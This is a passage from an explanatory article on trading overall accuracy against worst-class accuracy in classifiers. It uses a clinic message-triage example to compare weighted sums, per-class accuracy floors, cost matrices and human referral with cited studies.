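The break-even ratio also depends on which versions are available. Suppose the clinic can get a third version with 80% accuracy on urgent messages and 98% on routine ones. Moving from 60/99 to 80/98 catches 4 more urgent messages and adds about 10 false alarms, or 2.5 false alarms per extra catch. Moving from 80/98 to 90/95 catches only 2 more and adds about 29 false alarms, or 14.7 per extra catch. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the clinic should now choose 80/98, although 90/95 was the better of the original two.

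### A setting that trades one accuracy for the other

An early vision-language study offers the same choice through a single number. Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Diversity*, gave each class many descriptions instead of one caption. A language model listed different kinds of each object, the states it can be in, likely backgrounds and so on. The score of a class is the mean of its k highest similarities to the image:

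score(c) = (1/k) × the sum of the k largest cos(v, t(c, d)) over the descriptions d of class c

A made-up example with four descriptions per class shows what k does:

| Image | Similarities for "fox" | Similarities for "wolf" | Answer with k = 4 | k = 2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic fox | 0.32, 0.22, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.27, 0.26, 0.26, 0.25 | wolf | fox | fox |
| Ordinary wolf | 0.31, 0.22, 0.22, 0.21 | 0.30, 0.29, 0.29, 0.28 | wolf | wolf | fox |

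Averaging all four similarities misses the Arctic fox because only one description of foxes fits it. With k = 1, a single misleading description is enough to misclassify the wolf as a fox.

Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern in their tests, which used hundreds of descriptions per class. As they lowered k, overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst 5% of classes rose together at first, with much larger gains for the worst classes. Then overall accuracy fell while the worst classes went on improving. They show this trade-off as a graph, but give figures for k = 16, compared with the usual single vector per class:

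| Test | Overall accuracy | Mean accuracy on worst 20% of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight datasets, CLIP and BLIP-2 | 73.2% → 74.8% | 44.9% → 47.5% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 68.5% → 69.9% | 34.4% → 37.3% |
| Flower species, CLIP | 66.1% → 70.7% | 2.1% → 4.4% |
| Pet breeds, CLIP | 92.7% → 92.3% | 78.8% → 77.4% |

Both figures improved in three of these four tests. They fell slightly in the fourth, on pet breeds, where animals of the same breed may vary too little for the extra descriptions to help.

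Averaging a class's description vectors before comparing them with the image also raised accuracy on the worst classes, but it lowered overall accuracy at most settings. The score then equals the mean similarity divided by the length of the average vector. That vector is shorter when the descriptions differ widely, so classes with varied descriptions get a higher score.

Newer measurements of vision-language models provide more information about groups than about classes. On five datasets, Tan and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate both on average and on the weaker group, but didn't close the gap between the two. Moving from the 7-billion to the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 raised average accuracy by 2.6 points but accuracy on the weaker group by only 0.8. For Qwen2.5-VL, moving from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised them by 1.0 and 0.7 points.

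### Three ways to define a compromise

**A weighted sum.** The developer picks a number λ between 0 and 1 and minimizes:

(1 − λ) × average error + λ × worst-class error

With λ = 0.5, version 90/95 wins with the lowest score, 7.6%, compared with 11.2% for 80/98 and 20.9% for 60/99. These equal weights treat a miss as 51 times as harmful as a false alarm, because one more miss adds 1/1,000 to the average error and 1/20 to the error on urgent messages, while one more false alarm adds only 1/1,000 to the average error. Version 80/98 wins if λ is between about 0.03 and 0.22, but the clinic can't derive a value in that range directly from what it knows about its patients.

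**A floor on every class accuracy.** The developer sets a minimum f(i) for each class and solves:

minimize the average error, subject to A(i) ≥ f(i) for every class i

If the clinic sets a floor of 90% on routine messages, it gets version 80/98 with a floor of 75% on urgent messages, and version 90/95 with a floor of 85%. No version meets a floor of 95% on urgent messages. A floor is easier to explain to doctors and patients than a value of λ, but the clinic needs enough labelled examples to check that a model meets it. With 150 urgent messages, a model must get at least 130 right (87%) for the lower end of its 95% Wilson interval to be above 80%.

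**A cost matrix.** The developer sets a cost C(i, j) for labelling an example of class i as j and minimizes the expected cost:

Σ π(i) × P(i, j) × C(i, j), summed over all i and j

Here π(i) is the share of class i in use, and P(i, j) is the share of its examples that the model labels j. A matrix can set the penalty for sending an emergency to self-care ten times as high as the penalty for sending it to a clinician within 48 hours. Both other methods ignore this difference. But the four triage classes have 12 possible errors, and someone has to set a penalty for each.

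If the model's probabilities are reliable, the program can choose the label with the lowest expected loss for each message. When a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, it should flag any message with more than a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of being urgent. The probabilities have to be accurate near that threshold, which is far from certain. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than ordinary fine-tuning did but left the models overconfident, while ordinary fine-tuning gave more reliable probabilities.

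| Compromise | Information it needs |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A value for λ; class frequencies in use |
| Floors | A minimum for each class; enough examples of each class to check it; class frequencies to choose among the versions that pass |
| Cost matrix | A cost for each kind of error; class frequencies; reliable probabilities if the program decides message by message |

A developer can't work out from any of the three how to adjust the model. In their work on class attributes, Zhang and colleagues calculate that, for two classes with normally distributed examples, the less common class needs a wider margin the rarer it is and the more its examples vary.

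### Referring doubtful cases to a person

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes a decision gate that accepts the model's top answer if its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model or a person. Coverage is the share of cases in which the gate accepts the model's answer.

Referral pays if it costs less than the best automatic label. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes both the cost of the review and the expert's own error rate. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss 20 and a nurse's review 0.4, and the nurse misses 5% of urgent messages but never raises a false alarm. If p is the probability that a message is urgent, the expected costs are:

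- label it routine: 20p
- label it urgent: 1 − p
- refer it: 0.4 + 0.05 × 20p = 0.4 + p

Referral has the lowest expected loss when p is between 2.1% and 30%. Below that range the program should answer "routine", and above it "urgent". If the loss assigned to a review were more than about 0.9, referral would never be the best choice.

The same paper combines costs with class-conditional prediction sets, which use a separate threshold for each class. The developer takes labelled examples of one class, notes the probability the model gave that class for each example, and picks a threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new message, the program lists every class whose probability reaches its threshold. It acts if the list has one entry and refers the message if there are more. For example, if the thresholds are 4% for urgent and 60% for routine, a message rated 10% urgent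 and 90% routine gets both labels, so a nurse reads it. If new messages resemble the labelled ones, the list includes the true class at least 90% of the time for each class separately. This guarantee requires at least 9 labelled examples per class, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

Stating the penalties for errors in the prompt is a poor substitute for a threshold. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) tested vision-language models on their memory of what they had seen, and the models were told the scoring rules. Under one scheme, a right answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 1, so answering raised the expected score only when confidence was above 25%. Under the other, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4, so confidence had to be above 80%. No model declined to answer much more often under the stricter scheme, and many scored below zero, which is worse than if they had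 never answered.

### When referral falls unevenly on classes

Referral only catches errors that the model is unsure about. Suppose a model labels 12 of 20 urgent messages correctly, and a confidence threshold refers 10 of the 20 to the nurse, including 8 that the model had right. The model gets only 4 of the remaining 10 right, so its accuracy is 40% on the urgent messages it keeps, down from 60% on all 20. If the nurse makes no mistakes, 14 of the 20 messages end up with the right label, two more than before, but 8 of the 10 she reviewed were already correct.

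*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found on five image and text datasets that referral raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups, and that it even lowered accuracy for some. Referral helped every group when training had first made the groups about equally accurate, which is a good reason to correct a biased classifier before adding a referral threshold.

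A rare class can also take up much of the reviewers' time. In *Too Much of the Same* (2026), three referral methods left 90% of cases to the model and sent the rest to reviewers. The minority class made up 38% to 48% of the referred cases, far more than its share of all cases. This helps if reviewers recognize the class better than the model does. In triage, though, urgent messages could wait in a queue more often than routine ones.

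How the program measures doubt makes a difference. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compares a measure of uncertainty about the critical classes with general measures, in a medical setting where the model keeps 80% of all cases. From its figures, the test had about 1,776 critical cases:

| Measure of doubt | Critical cases referred | Critical cases kept and missed | Critical cases kept and caught |
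|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about critical classes | 483 (27.2%) | about 390 | about 903 |
| Mutual information (a general measure) | 593 (33.4%) | about 401 | about 782 |

The class-specific measure misses a smaller share of the cases it keeps (30.2% against 33.9%), but the number of missed cases is almost the same. Its main benefit is that it sends 110 fewer critical cases to human review. Entropy, another general measure, sent 42.1% of the critical cases to review.

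No confidence score works best everywhere. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP on photographs from different contexts. On one dataset, using the highest class score as the confidence measure raised the error in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. *ViLU* (2025) found that two confidence measures for vision-language models were worse at detecting errors on datasets where the models were less accurate. If the same holds for classes, confidence is least reliable for the class where referral is most needed.

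Referral can be spread fairly evenly across groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models predicted whether students would answer questions correctly and passed the 20% most uncertain predictions to a teacher. Accuracy on the rest rose by 2.3 to 3.0 points, and the models referred predictions about the weakest students slightly less often than those about other students. The study divided its results by student ability, not by the class being predicted. A developer who adds referral to a classifier should publish, for each class, the share of cases referred, the error rate on the cases the model keeps, and the error rate after review.

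### Merging classes or asking for more information

Merging two classes that nobody can tell apart does no harm if both lead to the same action, but otherwise the clinic loses a distinction it needs. Suppose 1,000 messages include 20 emergencies and 60 that need a clinician within 48 hours. If the clinic treated both groups the same way, it would either send 60 patients to emergency care needlessly or make 20 emergencies wait. It could instead label both "needs a clinician" and have a nurse separate them, but the nurse would have to read 80 messages plus the false alarms.

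Comparing class names can help find candidates for merging. Moayeri and colleagues compared the text vectors of class names and, on one dataset, removed one name from each pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9, such as "toilet" and "bathroom/toilet". Their language model also listed gibbons under both "ape" and "monkey", and standard CLIP labelled only 14% of gibbons as apes, compared with 93.5% of other apes. Because the confusion is mostly about gibbons, it makes more sense to try a separate caption for them under "ape" than to merge apes and monkeys.

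More information can improve both classes at once. After each answer, the method in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) consults another language model if the expected reduction in error outweighs the cost of the query. Suppose a message to a clinic has a 30% chance of being urgent, so answering "routine" would be wrong 30% of the time. A second classifier that is right 90% of the time on both classes, with independent errors, would bring the expected error down to 10%. The query is worth making if the clinic values that 20-point reduction more than the fee. The method minimizes average error, so a clinic that cares more about missing urgent messages would have to set its own weights for the two kinds of error.

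They also point out that no way of combining the classifiers can beat the best possible decision based on all their answers. If a patient writes only "my stomach hurts", combining ten models won't reveal where the pain is or when it started. The clinic can ask the patient, but that takes time, and some patients won't reply. For a possible emergency, the clinic should send the message to a nurse immediately and question the patient while the message is in her queue.
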